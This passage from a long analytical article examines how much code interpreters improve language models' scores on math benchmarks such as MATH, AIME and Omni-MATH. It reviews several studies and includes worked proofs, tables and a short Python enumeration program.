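| Checking by code, majority vote | 16 | 83.54 | +3.66 |
| Checking by code, weighted vote | 16 | 84.32 | +0.78 |

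An ordinary majority vote accounts for about 70% of the rise from 69.7% to 84.3%. It needs no code, and researchers had already used it with answers reasoned out in words. The instruction to check added nearly the same amount with voting as without it, and the weights added less than a point. The weights do carry some information, since the vote did worse than an ordinary majority vote when Zhou and colleagues reversed them so that "False" counted most.

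Some comparisons blurred these distinctions. The technology site The Decoder compared the 84.3% with the 69.7% and called self-verification the key. The abstract of the first version compares 84.3% with 53.9%, an earlier GPT-4 result without code. That 30.4-point difference combines the effects of a different system, the use of code, the checks and fifteen extra attempts. No published score uses a 16-sample vote with the no-code instruction. Voting might have helped those answers more or less than it helped the answers with code, so the gain from using code under voting remains unknown.

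### More code and more right answers

Zhou and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the average number of code runs for their four instructions, and accuracy rose with the number of runs for most subjects and difficulty levels. In August 2023 they wrote that more frequent code use "induces a general improvement in accuracy". In the final version they changed this to "a possible positive correlation", which the data support better.

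Each line has only four points, one for each instruction, and the instructions differ in more than the amount of code. Allowing free use of code instead of a single block lets the model react to error messages. The fourth instruction adds a check and asks for smaller steps. Any of these changes could raise accuracy and increase the number of runs only as a side effect. If so, simply telling the model to run more code would not improve accuracy.

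The relationship also reverses when different problems are compared, because the model wrote more code for harder problems and solved fewer of them. An appendix to the paper lists how often each Python library appeared per solution and per block of code. Dividing the first rate by the second implies that correct solutions contained about 1.2 blocks on average and wrong ones about 1.5. Neither this difference nor the upward lines show that code caused the wrong or right answers.

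The comparison between checking in words and checking with code is better evidence that code helped, because the model was told to check its answer in both conditions but used Python to do so in only one. To measure the effect of the number of code runs, an evaluator could keep the prompt fixed and set the harness to block further calls after the first, second or fourth.

### Words, programs and both

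Gou and colleagues compared three ways of answering: words only, a program only (as in PAL), and a mixture in which the model reasons in words, writes a program, reads its output and continues. On MATH, GPT-4 scored 61.6% with the mixture, 9.8 points higher than with programs only and 19.1 points higher than with words only. The 9.8-point gain is the more reliable figure because the words-only score of 42.5% came from an earlier study by other researchers.

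They also trained separate versions of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, on the same amount of MATH data in each format. The version trained on a mixture of words and programs scored 29.0 points higher than the one trained on words alone and 6.7 points higher than the one trained on programs alone. Because the models were trained differently, the 29-point gap doesn't measure the gain from using a tool. It does suggest that a weak model may gain more from learning to hand its calculations to a program than from learning to write them out.

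The trained ToRA models used an average of just 1.02 rounds of code per problem. On nearly every problem they wrote some reasoning, ran one program and stated the answer. So although only the mixture lets the model see an error and try again, most of its lead over programs must have come from the words around the program. This also helps to explain why lifting the one-block limit added only 2.1 points for Zhou and colleagues. Their one-block condition already let the model reason in words before it wrote the code, which pure PAL does not.

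Reasoning in words as well as code helped more in some subjects than in others. On precalculus, a 34-billion-parameter model that only wrote programs scored 15.8%, while versions that also reasoned in words scored at least 29.9%. In counting and probability, the difference was no more than one percentage point. Precalculus problems often require applying an identity or rewriting an expression before there is anything to compute, whereas a program can solve many counting problems by listing every case.

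Gou and colleagues then read 100 failed attempts by ToRA on MATH and sorted them by cause:

| Cause of failure | Share (%) |
|---|---:|
| Faulty reasoning | 38 |
| Misread diagram | 21 |
| Unsuitable use of a tool | 10 |
| Syntax error that the model never fixed | 9 |
| Error while the program ran | 9 |
| Invented numbers or answers | 5 |
| Correct answer marked wrong | 5 |
| Problem that the model could not turn into a program | 3 |

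Failures in using the tool make up 28% of the errors, and better coding should remove many of them. Faulty reasoning and misread diagrams account for more than twice as many. The model had to work out each diagram from drawing commands, which is consistent with the small effect of code-based checking on geometry. Another 5% of the errors are correct answers that the scoring program marked wrong.

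### InternLM2 with and without an interpreter

By early 2024 developers of open models were publishing scores with and without an interpreter for the same model. InternLM, the project behind the InternLM2 models, gave these figures for its 20-billion-parameter chat model:

| InternLM2-Chat-20B | Without interpreter (%) | With interpreter (%) | Tool gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K | 79.6 | 84.5 | +4.9 |
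| MATH | 32.5 | 51.2 | +18.7 |

InternLM2's gain of 18.7 points on MATH is about twice the 8.9 points that GPT-4 gained in Zhou and colleagues' closest comparison. InternLM2 had far more room to improve, since it solved only a third of the problems without the interpreter. Its training could also have inflated the gain by making it dependent on the tool, but there is no obvious sign of this, because its score without the interpreter was still higher than the 28.0% that InternLM lists for GPT-3.5. Only the runs with the interpreter used the ReAct prompt format, so the gain also includes any effect of that change.

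InternLM also compares the 51.2% with 45.8% for GPT-4, but GPT-4 got that score without Python. GPT-4 had reached 51.8% in Gou and colleagues' results using a single program per problem.

A sample record on the project's page shows how the model could use the format. The problem is to find b when a is 4, given that the point (a, b) lies on the line 3x + 2y = 12. The model left the thought before the tool call empty and wrote a short program that set up the equation and solved it with SymPy, Python's library for symbolic algebra. The program returned 0, which the model gave as its answer. The interpreter cannot have made much difference on this problem, because solving 12 + 2y = 12 is easy without a computer.

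The effect was less even on MathBench. According to the *InternLM2 Technical Report*, the interpreter improved results in most categories but caused small losses in some, which the developers attribute to incorrect use of the tool. The 20-billion-parameter model made notable gains on theory questions, and the 7-billion-parameter model on application problems. The developers suggest that differences in the models' training data may partly explain this.

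The gains on application problems are unsurprising. The gains on theory questions are harder to explain, because Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) designed the theory questions in *MathBench* to test understanding of mathematical ideas rather than calculation. Scores on these questions could still have risen in at least three ways.

First, code can rule out false statements. Suppose a multiple-choice question offers A⁻¹B⁻¹ and B⁻¹A⁻¹ as formulas for the inverse of the matrix product AB. A model that might otherwise answer incorrectly can test both on two random matrices. One example can't prove the correct formula, but it can eliminate the wrong one, which is enough to choose the answer.

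Second, ReAct prompts the model to write a thought before each action, and this writing may help a model that would otherwise have picked an option immediately. In that case, the improvement would come from the prompt, even if the model never ran any code.

The third possibility comes from MathBench's circular evaluation, which gives credit for a question only if the model answers it correctly under every ordering of the options tested. If a model is right 80% of the time under each of four orderings, and its errors are independent, it earns credit on 0.8⁴, or 41%, of questions. At 90%, it earns credit on 66%. Real errors are not independent, so the effect would be smaller, but a modest improvement in consistency could still look like a large gain in knowledge.

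The developers could have narrowed down the cause by reporting how often the models ran code on theory questions. If the models rarely ran code, the format or the scoring would be the more likely cause. The same count would also help explain the losses.

### Original problems, read by hand

MATH had been public since 2021, so any of these models could have been trained on its problems. Davis and Aaronson (2023) avoided this by writing 105 new problems in mathematics and science for *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*. They gave the problems to GPT-4 with Code Interpreter and, separately, to GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha, an online service that answers mathematical and factual queries. They read every output themselves.

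In Davis and Aaronson's tests, GPT-4 with Code Interpreter scored 10 out of 32 on problems with elaborate numerical answers and 13.8 out of 20 on a second numerical set, which they meant to be more natural and interesting. On 53 questions that need no calculation, it scored 34.2, where random guessing would score 22.6. GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha had similar totals. Davis and Aaronson were confident that either tool made GPT-4 much stronger on such problems, but acknowledged that they had no experimental evidence for this because they had run few tests on GPT-4 alone. Their scores therefore don't measure how much either tool helped.

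GPT-4 called Code Interpreter on only three of the 53 calculation-free questions, so that score is almost no evidence about the effect of running code. Several of its mistakes were in spatial reasoning. One question asks whether Joe and Beth can each live 10 miles from Lake Michigan and 100 miles from each other. They can, because the lake is long, but GPT-4 answered no with either tool.

The outputs mostly showed how well GPT-4 used its tools. In a problem about two bank accounts growing at different rates, GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha wrote a loop over the years and got the right answer. With Code Interpreter, which is better suited to loops, it worked through the years in words and got the wrong answer. In another problem, GPT-4 tried to estimate a tiny probability by random simulation, which fails because the event almost never occurs in the sample. It also ran code that could not help, such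 as a block that stored the weights of all the gold and uranium ever mined and printed them back. In a plot of accuracy against code use, that block would count as much as one that solved the problem.

A year later Davis gave the same problems to o1-preview, an early reasoning model that OpenAI had released without a code interpreter. It solved 24 of the 32 elaborate numerical problems, 48 of the 53 calculation-free ones and 18 of the remaining 20 (Davis, 2024, *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*). The first figure may be slightly too high, since Davis's notes describe mistakes on two problems not among the eight counted as wrong. The problems and answers had also been online since September 2023, though Davis doubted this had much effect.

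Better reasoning thus improved results on these problems more than Python had for GPT-4. Because o1-preview was a different model, the comparison can't show how much an interpreter would have helped it. Most of its errors involved spatial reasoning, where code had been little help before. But in one long calculation of the entropy of a probability distribution, it set up the problem correctly and then dropped a factor of π².

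## When code still raises the scores of reasoning models

Reasoning models can work out in words much of what GPT-4 needed Python to calculate. The best of them make so few mistakes on the MATH problems that an interpreter can barely raise their scores. On harder competition problems, an interpreter can still raise scores by ten points or more, but the clearest gains come from models trained to use one.

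### Almost no room left on MATH

*TIDE-Bench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems with and without tools on six sets of 500 questions. One set came from MATH and another from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems. On the mathematics sets, nearly all the tool calls were to Python.

| Model | MATH without tools (%) | MATH with tools (%) | Omni-MATH without tools (%) | Omni-MATH with tools (%) |
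|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 93.8 | 92.0 | 30.8 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.6 | 91.4 | 32.2 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 88.0 | 34.8 | 32.0 |
| GPT-5 | 98.4 | 98.8 | 63.8 | 64.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.6 | 97.8 | 68.4 | 60.0 |

GPT-5 solved 492 of the 500 MATH problems without tools, so an interpreter could have raised its score by at most 1.6 points. With the interpreter, GPT-5 solved two more problems and GPT-5.4 solved four fewer. Differences that small can appear when the same model repeats a test.

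One printed rollout shows how little code contributes on an easy problem. Asked how many integers t have a square root between 2 and 3.5, Qwen3-4B squared the limits, listed the integers from 5 to 12, and then wrote a Python program to count those eight numbers.

Qwen3-32B's drop on MATH is too large to be due to chance. The model failed only 16 problems without tools, so at most 16 could go from wrong to right with them. Because it solved 44 fewer problems overall with tools, at most 60 went from right to wrong. At most 76 problems therefore changed outcome, so McNemar's statistic is at least 44²/76, or about 25.

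GPT-5.4 lost 8.4 points on Omni-MATH, even though that benchmark leaves plenty of room for improvement. Bad code can't be the main reason, because GPT-5.4 ran Python an average of 0.005 times per question across all six sets, or roughly 15 times in 3,000 questions, and its net loss on Omni-MATH alone was 42 answers. The prompt that offered the tools is a more likely cause, as it was for Qwen3-30B-Thinking on BeyondAIME.

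Qwen3-4B's rise of 5 points is equally weak evidence that code helps. The model ran Python about 39 times in 3,000 questions. To account for its 25 extra correct answers, nearly two-thirds of those runs would have had to turn a wrong answer on Omni-MATH into a right one. The length limits may have mattered more. For most models, Li and colleagues list a maximum of 2,048 tokens without tools and 4,096 with them, which would favour the tool condition on long problems. How these limits worked is unclear, though, because tool-enabled rollouts on Omni-MATH averaged 6,162 tokens.

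Li and colleagues conclude that code helps with mathematics only when the model first turns the problem into a correct procedure. This is plausible for the systems that ran code often, but GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-4B hardly used the tool, so their scores mainly reflect performance with code available but rarely run.

### A model trained to use Python

Cheng and colleagues started from Qwen3-30B-Thinking, whose score on BeyondAIME fell from 66% to 58% when they gave it access to Python. They first fine-tuned it on a larger model's solutions, some with code and some in words alone. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely, on 4,325 olympiad-level problems. Each problem had one version with Python and one without. They rewarded the model for correct answers and gave no extra reward for using Python.

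They named the result TRICE-30B and tested it on five sets of competition problems. The last column of the table below shows the gain from using Python, divided by the share of rollouts that failed without it.

| TRICE-30B | Without Python (%) | With Python (%) | Tool gain | Share of failures removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME 2025 | 89.2 | 99.2 | +10.0 | 93% |
| HMMT 2025 | 81.7 | 92.5 | +10.8 | 59% |
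| BeyondAIME | 71.0 | 82.5 | +11.5 | 40% |
| IMOAnswerBench | 72.3 | 80.3 | +8.0 | 29% |
| APEX 2025 | 0.0 | 16.7 | +16.7 | 17% |

Without Python, TRICE-30B scores at least as high as the original model on every set, and 5 points higher on BeyondAIME, so a lowered baseline does not explain these gains.

Python raised the AIME and APEX scores by a fairly similar number of points, but it removed nearly all the failures on AIME and only a sixth of those on APEX, a set of olympiad problems on which most open models score close to zero. The AIME gain can't grow much further, because 99.2% is 238 correct attempts out of 240, with eight attempts at each of 30 problems.

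The APEX result is based on very few answers. Cheng and colleagues' scores on this set are all multiples of 1/36, which suggests 36 scored rollouts per model. A score of 16.7% would then be six correct rollouts, which could all come from two problems.

Training reversed Python's effect on the 30B model, which helps reconcile the two studies. On the same BeyondAIME problems, Python lowered the untrained version's score by 8 points and raised the trained version's by 11.5. GPT-5 had too little room for improvement on MATH to make a similar gain. But room for improvement is not enough on its own, since GPT-5.4 failed nearly a third of Omni-MATH and still gained nothing from code. The test set-ups also differed, with Li and colleagues allowing at most five code calls per problem and Cheng and colleagues allowing 128.

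How a model learns to use the tool also seems to matter. Cheng and colleagues compared two larger models as teachers for a 4B student. Both teachers solved 99.2% of AIME 2025 with Python, but GPT-OSS-120B wrote many short pieces of code that built on earlier variables, while MiniMax-M2.7 tended to write longer, self-contained programs and ran no code on a third of the problems. GPT-OSS-120B's student made 29.3 calls per problem, and MiniMax-M2.7's made 1.2. GPT-OSS-120B's student was more accurate and used about half as many tokens. A small model can write a ten-line program more reliably than a long one, and working in short steps lets it use each result to decide on the next.

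Cheng and colleagues also argue that using a larger model that reasons in words cannot replace using Python. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which has almost eight times as many parameters as TRICE-30B, scores 71.8% on BeyondAIME without tools. TRICE-30B scores 71.0% without Python and 82.5% with it, so Python raised its score by 11.5 points, far more than the 0.8-point difference between the two models without tools. However, the larger model did not receive the same training as TRICE-30B and might also have benefited from that training.

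### Four uses of code

To find out what the code was for, Cheng and colleagues had another model, Gemini-3-Flash, assign one main purpose to each rollout in which TRICE-30B solved the problem. They defined four purposes:

- discovering patterns, by computing small cases that may reveal a rule
- searching cases, by going through a large space of possible solutions
- offloading computation, when the model already knows what to calculate
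- checking conjectures that the model has reached in words

Discovery and search were more common than exact arithmetic. The labels are rough because a single rollout can combine several of these uses. They also exclude the failed rollouts, where code may have served other purposes.

In the example of discovery, the task is to find the sum of all "good" integers k up to 1997. An integer k is good if there are positive integers a < b with a³ = (ka + 1)b + k. TRICE-30B tried every a up to 2,000 and found 16 good values of k: the integers from 2 to 12, plus 27, 30, 64, 112 and 418.

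Adding up that list gives 728, which is wrong. The unbroken run ends at 12 only because the search ended at 2,000. Every k from 2 upwards works with a = k³ and b = k⁵ − k, but a is 1,728 for k = 12 and 2,197 for k = 13, which is past the search limit. All the integers from 2 to 1997 are therefore good, and their sum is 1,995,002. The program's output hinted at the general rule, but it took algebra to derive the rule and extend the result beyond the search limit.

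In the search example, TRICE-30B solved the problem almost entirely with code. Sixty real numbers in a circle sum to zero, and neighbours differ by at most 1. The task is to find the largest possible sum of five numbers spaced twelve apart. TRICE-30B passed the conditions to a linear-programming solver, a standard routine for maximising a quantity under such constraints, and got 15. Solving the problem by hand means arguing that the five chosen numbers should be equal peaks of height 3, with the values falling by 1 at each step away from a peak.

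Offloading is the plain calculator use, and it would have helped with the sixteen-term sum that GPT-4 could not add up in words.

### A necklace counted in two ways

A problem from BeyondAIME shows how enumeration can replace a derivation. The task is to count the different necklaces of 16 red or blue beads in which no three neighbouring beads have the same colour. Two necklaces count as the same if rotating or flipping one gives the other.

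The usual method is Burnside's lemma, which counts the colourings that each symmetry of the necklace leaves unchanged and averages the counts. The 32 symmetries are 16 rotations (including no rotation at all) and 16 reflections.

No rotation leaves all 2,206 permitted colourings unchanged. A half-turn leaves 46 unchanged, each of the two quarter-turns leaves 6, and each of the four rotations that repeat after eight steps leaves 2. The other eight rotations leave none, because they would require every bead to have the same colour. The rotations contribute

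2,206 + 46 + 2 × 6 + 4 × 2 = 2,272

Eight reflections have an axis through two beads, and each leaves 42 colourings unchanged. The other eight have an axis between beads, and each leaves 26 unchanged. Together the reflections contribute 8 × 42 + 8 × 26 = 544, so the answer is (2,272 + 544)/32 = 88.

A model can make a mistake on any number in this derivation. Qwen3-30B-Thinking, which answered 75 on this problem, used the same lemma in words but reached a total of 2,420 instead of 2,816.

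The alternative is to go through all 2¹⁶, or 65,536, colourings. For each permitted colouring that has not yet come up, the program adds one to the count and marks all its rotations and reflections as seen:

```python
from itertools import product
n, seen, count = 16, set(), 0
for c in product("RB", repeat=n):
    if c in seen or any(c[i-2] == c[i-1] == c[i] for i in range(n)):
        continue
    count += 1
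    for k in range(n):
        turned = c[k:] + c[:k]
        seen.update([turned, turned[::-1]])
print(count)
```

The program outputs 88 without using group theory or counting each kind of symmetry separately. TRICE-30B used both methods. It applied Burnside's lemma, using Python to count the unchanged colourings, and then checked the result with a longer program of this type. Its session kept its state between calls, so the check could reuse the list of 2,206 colourings from an earlier call.

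Enumeration works here because the necklace is short. A 60-bead necklace has more than 10¹⁸ colourings, too many to list, so the model would need the lemma or another method.

### A problem where code did not supply the idea

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, print a rollout on a problem about two cubic equations:

pz³ + 2qz² + 2rz + s = 0 and qz³ + 2pz² + 2sz + r = 0

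The task is to find the largest λ such that, for all positive numbers p, q, r and s, at least one root z = a + bi of the two equations satisfies |b| ≥ λ|a|.

The model first set all four numbers to 1. Both equations then become (z + 1)(z² + z + 1) = 0, and the largest ratio |b|/|a| among the roots is √3, so λ can't be greater than √3. The model then used Python to find the roots of the first equation for three other choices of the numbers. The ratios were about 5.8, about 4.9 and, where a was nearly zero, a very large number. These results made √3 a reasonable guess but didn't prove it, because the program had tried only three of infinitely many choices.

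√3 is the right answer, but the model's proof is wrong. Its conclusion that every non-real root has a ratio of at least √3 is false, because with p = 1, q = 1.5, r = 2 and s = 2 the first equation has the roots −1 ± i, whose ratio is 1.

A correct proof has to play the two equations off against each other. Suppose every root of a cubic z³ + uz² + vz + w, with positive coefficients, had a ratio below √3. Any non-real roots would then have negative real parts, and the roots would be −t and −ρ(cos θ ± i sin θ) with θ less than 60°. Since cos θ is more than ½,

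uv = (t + 2ρ cos θ)(ρ² + 2ρt cos θ) > ρ(ρ + t)² ≥ 4ρ²t = 4w

If all three roots are real, uv is at least 9w, so uv > 4w holds again. For the first equation this inequality means qr > ps, and for the second it means ps > qr. These can't both be true, so one of the equations always has a root with a ratio of at least √3.

Python could have tested the inequality on a million random cubics in a few seconds. It could not have suggested comparing qr with ps.

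### Solutions within reach of a token budget

Lin and Xu also give two theorems as a general argument for why tools should help. Both concern the set of solutions a model can produce, which they call its support.

The first theorem compares a model that has a tool with the same model without it. Suppose a solution y* to problem x has to include the output of a function whose values look completely random, an idealised version of the hash functions used in cryptography. With the tool, the model runs the function. Without it, the model can only guess, and it guesses an m-bit output correctly with probability 2⁻ᵐ. The two probabilities of writing the full solution are related by

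q(y* | x) = 2⁻ᵐ · p(y* | x)

where p is for the model with the tool and q for the model without it. For a large m, the second probability is negligible. This proves that problems exist which only the model with the tool has a realistic chance of solving. Competition problems rarely resemble them, because a good argument can usually take the place of a calculation.

The second theorem, which is closer to practice, gives each rollout a budget of B tokens to cover the prompt, the model's text, and the tool's inputs and outputs. Lin and Xu define a strategy as the set of all solutions that use the same basic algorithm. A strategy is feasible if the model has a nonzero probability of writing out at least one of those solutions within the budget. They argue that for any budget, some problems are large enough that every strategy feasible without the tool is also feasible with it, and the tool makes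 other strategies feasible too.

The necklace problem is a good example of this. The program above takes a couple of hundred tokens, but going through 65,536 colourings in words, at one token per bead, would take more than a million. Cheng and colleagues stopped rollouts at 80,000 tokens.

It also shows how much depends on the definition of a strategy. A model reasoning in words can't enumerate the colourings, but it can use Burnside's lemma, which needs only a page. The theorem counts this as a different strategy, so it establishes that enumeration is out of reach without establishing that the problem is. Lin and Xu's other assumptions also favour the tool:

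- The length of a program does not grow with the size of the problem. This is true of a loop over ten million integers. It is not true of their example of 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns if the model has to type in the million coefficients.
- Running time costs nothing, whereas a real sandbox has a time limit.
- A model with a tool can do whatever it could do without one, simply by leaving the tool alone. The probability of this is above zero, which is all that the theorem requires, but the losses on BeyondAIME and Omni-MATH suggest that it can be lower than before.

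Because of the last point, the theorem implies nothing about average accuracy. Suppose a model without a tool solves 70 of 100 problems on every attempt and never solves the others. With a tool, it can solve 90 of them, but has only a 75% chance of solving each one on a given attempt. It can now solve 20 more problems, but its average accuracy has dropped from 70% to 67.5%.

Pass@k with a large k matches the theory better, because one correct attempt is enough to count a problem as solved. Lin and Xu trained the open model Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning with Python and gave it up to 256 attempts per problem. They compared it with plain Qwen3-8B without Python on AIME and on 512 of the hardest Omni-MATH problems.

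| | AIME 2025, plain model (%) | AIME 2025, trained with Python (%) | Omni-MATH, plain model (%) | Omni-MATH, trained with Python (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| pass@1 | 51.8 | 68.4 | 35.9 | 51.3 |
| pass@16 | 76.1 | 91.2 | 55.7 | 72.3 |
| pass@256 | 86.7 | 96.7 | 68.4 | 82.0 |

On Omni-MATH, the trained model solved 79 problems that the plain model never solved in 256 attempts, and the plain model solved 9 that the trained model never did. This is what one would expect if Python lets a model find solutions it could not find otherwise.

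However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of Python, because only one of the two models had the extra training. Lin and Xu also trained a version in words alone but did not use it for these figures. Their choice is partly defensible, because earlier studies found that training in words tends to raise pass@1 but leave the trained model behind the original at large k. The model without extra training may therefore be the harder one to beat at pass@256. At pass@1, however, training alone could account for much of the gap.

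The same problem affects their most surprising finding. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how well each Omni-MATH problem suits a standard algorithm. The trained model's lead was largest on the highest-rated problems, but it was still about 9 points at pass@256 on those that depend mostly on abstract insight. Lin and Xu take this as evidence that code helps with abstract problems too, by letting the model test guesses. Their rollout on the two cubics shows the model doing this, but the extra training could have produced some or all of the 9 points.

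In a further experiment, Lin and Xu adjusted the training to favour early code calls. On AIME 2025, the model's first call came after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000, and the average number of code runs per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy stayed the same. So the student that learned from GPT-OSS-120B probably did better for a reason other than its number of calls, such as shorter programs with fewer errors.

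### Reinforcement learning with and without code

In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained both models needed for Lin and Xu's comparison. Both started as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model that does not write long reasoning by default. The researchers trained one copy on worked solutions with code, then used reinforcement learning with an interpreter. They trained the other on solutions in words, then used reinforcement learning without an interpreter. In both cases, the reward depended only on whether the final answer was right.

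| Version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before training | 26.7 | 11.9 |
| After worked solutions with code | 40.9 | 34.5 |
| After reinforcement learning in words | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| After reinforcement learning with code | 67.0 | 49.3 |

The copy with code scored 27 points higher on AIME 2024 than the copy without it, after 400 training steps rather than 1,080. On AIME 2025 its lead was 12.6 points. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so these leads correspond to about eight problems and four problems. Averaging over 32 attempts at each problem does not increase the number of problems tested.

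These leads are not tool gains, because the two models differ in training as well as in access to Python. Feng and colleagues do not report a score for the code-trained model with its interpreter switched off. Such a model might score poorly when reasoning only in words, as Qwen3-4B-Thinking did after training only on solutions with code. The more important finding for a developer is that, on these problems, training the same starting model with an interpreter worked better than training it without one.

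The responses also became about 40% shorter during reinforcement learning with code. Feng and colleagues attribute much of this to programs replacing long calculations in words, as we would expect from Lin and Xu's argument about tokens.

Their MATH-500 scores, from a year earlier, show the same ceiling as TIDE-Bench. The code-trained model scored 93.1%, and s1-32B, a reasoning model without code, scored 93.0%. On AIME 2024, the same two models were 10 points apart. An evaluator who looked only at MATH-500 would have concluded that the interpreter made no difference.

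### Frontier scores in late 2026

Since then, the strongest models have come close to perfect scores on much harder tests. One is FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult problems whose answers a program can check. The best score for 2025 was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. By September 2026 it was 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on a revised version of Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark.

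Neither the 94% nor the 98% score comes with a statement of whether the model could run code, and measuring the gain from a tool requires scores both with and without it. If GPT-6 Astra reached 98% without running code, an interpreter could add at most 2 percentage points. If it had Python throughout, its score without Python might be much lower, and the gain could be large. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a record of 170 for the same model on Epoch AI's mathematics index, but that score doesn't show the size of the gain either, because an index of this kind combines results from several tests into one number.

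Scores on unsolved problems still have a lot of room to rise. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were open in August 2026. Each AI system had a budget of $300 per problem and had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and four other systems solved none.

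This benchmark would be poorly suited to measuring what an interpreter adds. Without Lean, a system can't check its proof before submitting it, so removing all software would change the task. An evaluator could keep Lean and withhold only Python, which a system might use to search for counterexamples. But GPT-6 Astra solved only two of the 68 problems, so gaining or losing one solution would change its score by 1.5 percentage points, half its total.

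## What a correct answer reached with code does and does not show

MATH and AIME problems are graded only on the final answer, whereas Lean checks each step of a proof. A model with a code interpreter may have reached a correct answer through a sound argument or through a search that happened to stop in the right place.

### A thousand cases and no proof

A classic exercise is to find every positive integer n that divides 2ⁿ − 1. A model can test the first thousand with one line of Python:

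```python
print([n for n in range(1, 1001) if (2**n - 1) % n == 0])
```

Suppose a model is asked to find every positive integer n that divides 2ⁿ − 1, and it runs a program that tests n from 1 to 1,000. The program outputs `[1]`, and the model correctly answers "only n = 1". But the program didn't test any number above 1,000, so its output doesn't prove the answer. If the problem used 2ⁿ − 3 instead, the same search would still output `[1]`, but "only n = 1" would be wrong, because n = 4,700,063,497 also works.

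Justifying the answer requires an argument that covers every n. Suppose some n greater than 1 divides 2ⁿ − 1, and let p be the smallest prime factor of n. Let d be the smallest positive exponent for which p divides 2ᵈ − 1. Then d divides n, and by Fermat's little theorem it also divides p − 1, so d is smaller than p. Any prime factor of d would be a prime factor of n smaller than p. Since n has no such factor, d = 1 and p divides 2 − 1 = 1, which is impossible.

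A correct answer also doesn't show that the model used the tool's output. The exercise is well known, so the model may have been able to answer it without running code. To test this, an evaluator could make the sandbox return `[1, 341]` instead. If the model then answers 1 and 341, its answer depended on the output. If it still answers only 1, it either didn't need the output or rejected it as suspect.

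An answer can be justified even when it depends on the tool. The necklace program went through every colouring, so its count is proved by cases, provided the program is correct.

### Tool-Induced Myopia

Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, use the term "Tool-Induced Myopia" for reasoning that narrows to what the tool can compute. Such a model tries examples instead of proving a claim, or stops once the code returns something plausible. The term doesn't cover a model that uses code for exact calculation and also gives the derivation.

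Their main example is to minimise

a/(b³ + 4) + b/(c³ + 4) + c/(d³ + 4) + d/(a³ + 4)

for non-negative a, b, c and d that add up to 4. With Python, the model tried a few patterns and some random values, found nothing below 2/3, and declared 2/3 the global minimum. That is correct but unproved. Without Python, the same model looked for critical points with calculus and then checked the boundary. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues present this as the properly reasoned solution, but the printed version has a gap too, because it considers only the symmetric critical point.

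A full proof is short. For b ≥ 0, 1/(b³ + 4) is at least 1/4 − b/12, since this rearranges to b(b + 1)(b − 2)² ≥ 0. Applying the same bound to all four terms gives a sum of at least 1 − (a + c)(b + d)/12. The two factors add up to 4, so their product is at most 4 and the sum is at least 2/3. The numerical search could have helped to find this proof, because it puts the minimum where two neighbouring variables are 2 and the others are 0, and the bound is exact at those two values.

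To measure the effect, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues assembled PYMATH, a set of 1,679 competition problems, 1,448 of them from Omni-MATH. A language model picked problems for which it judged Python helpful but not sufficient. They tested seven models on 1,000 of the problems, with and without each company's own interpreter, and kept the rest for training. Besides accuracy, they used three measures of reasoning, which they applied only to correct answers:

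- The win rate is how often GPT-5, acting as judge, preferred the reasoning in one condition to the reasoning in the other.
- The miss rate is the share of steps in the reference solution that the model's solution lacks.
- The step score comes from a process reward model, which is a model trained to spot faulty steps.

In the table, arrows run from the score without Python to the score with it.

| Model | Problems on which it ran code (%) | Accuracy (%) | Win rate with Python (%) | Miss rate (%) | Step score (%) |
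|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 16.4 | 30.0 → 28.7 | 41.4 | 45.7 → 49.9 | 93.0 → 88.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.9 | 24.6 → 27.0 | 45.6 | 48.1 → 49.9 | 88.6 → 85.9 |
| o4-mini | 60.7 | 45.1 → 64.4 | 50.9 | 45.5 → 47.6 | 73.6 → 67.9 |
| GPT-5 | 73.7 | 67.5 → 71.9 | 44.0 | 38.8 → 43.8 | 57.5 → 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.3 | 24.3 → 25.1 | 47.3 | 54.2 → 56.6 | 65.0 → 68.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.0 | 45.4 → 45.7 | 45.4 | 40.2 → 40.9 | 81.5 → 78.8 |
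| Claude Opus 4 | 99.8 | 28.0 → 40.5 | 58.6 | 50.9 → 52.8 | 77.9 → 57.8 |
| Average | 47.3 | 37.6 → 43.3 | 47.6 | 45.9 → 48.8 | 76.7 → 71.1 |

On average, Python raised accuracy by 5.7 points while all three measures of reasoning got worse. However, the win rates fit the proposed explanation poorly. Python lowered GPT-4.1-mini's win rate the most, even though that model ran code on only a sixth of the problems. Claude Opus 4 ran code on nearly all of them, and the judge preferred the solutions it wrote with Python to those it wrote without. For the models that seldom ran code, having the tool available may have changed the solutions more than its output did.

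The other two measures also have weaknesses. The process reward model gives GPT-4.1-mini a far higher score than GPT-5, which solved more than twice as many problems, and Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that such models judge long reasoning badly. The miss rate penalises any valid solution that differs from the reference. A model that counted the necklaces by listing them would miss every step of a reference solution based on Burnside's lemma.

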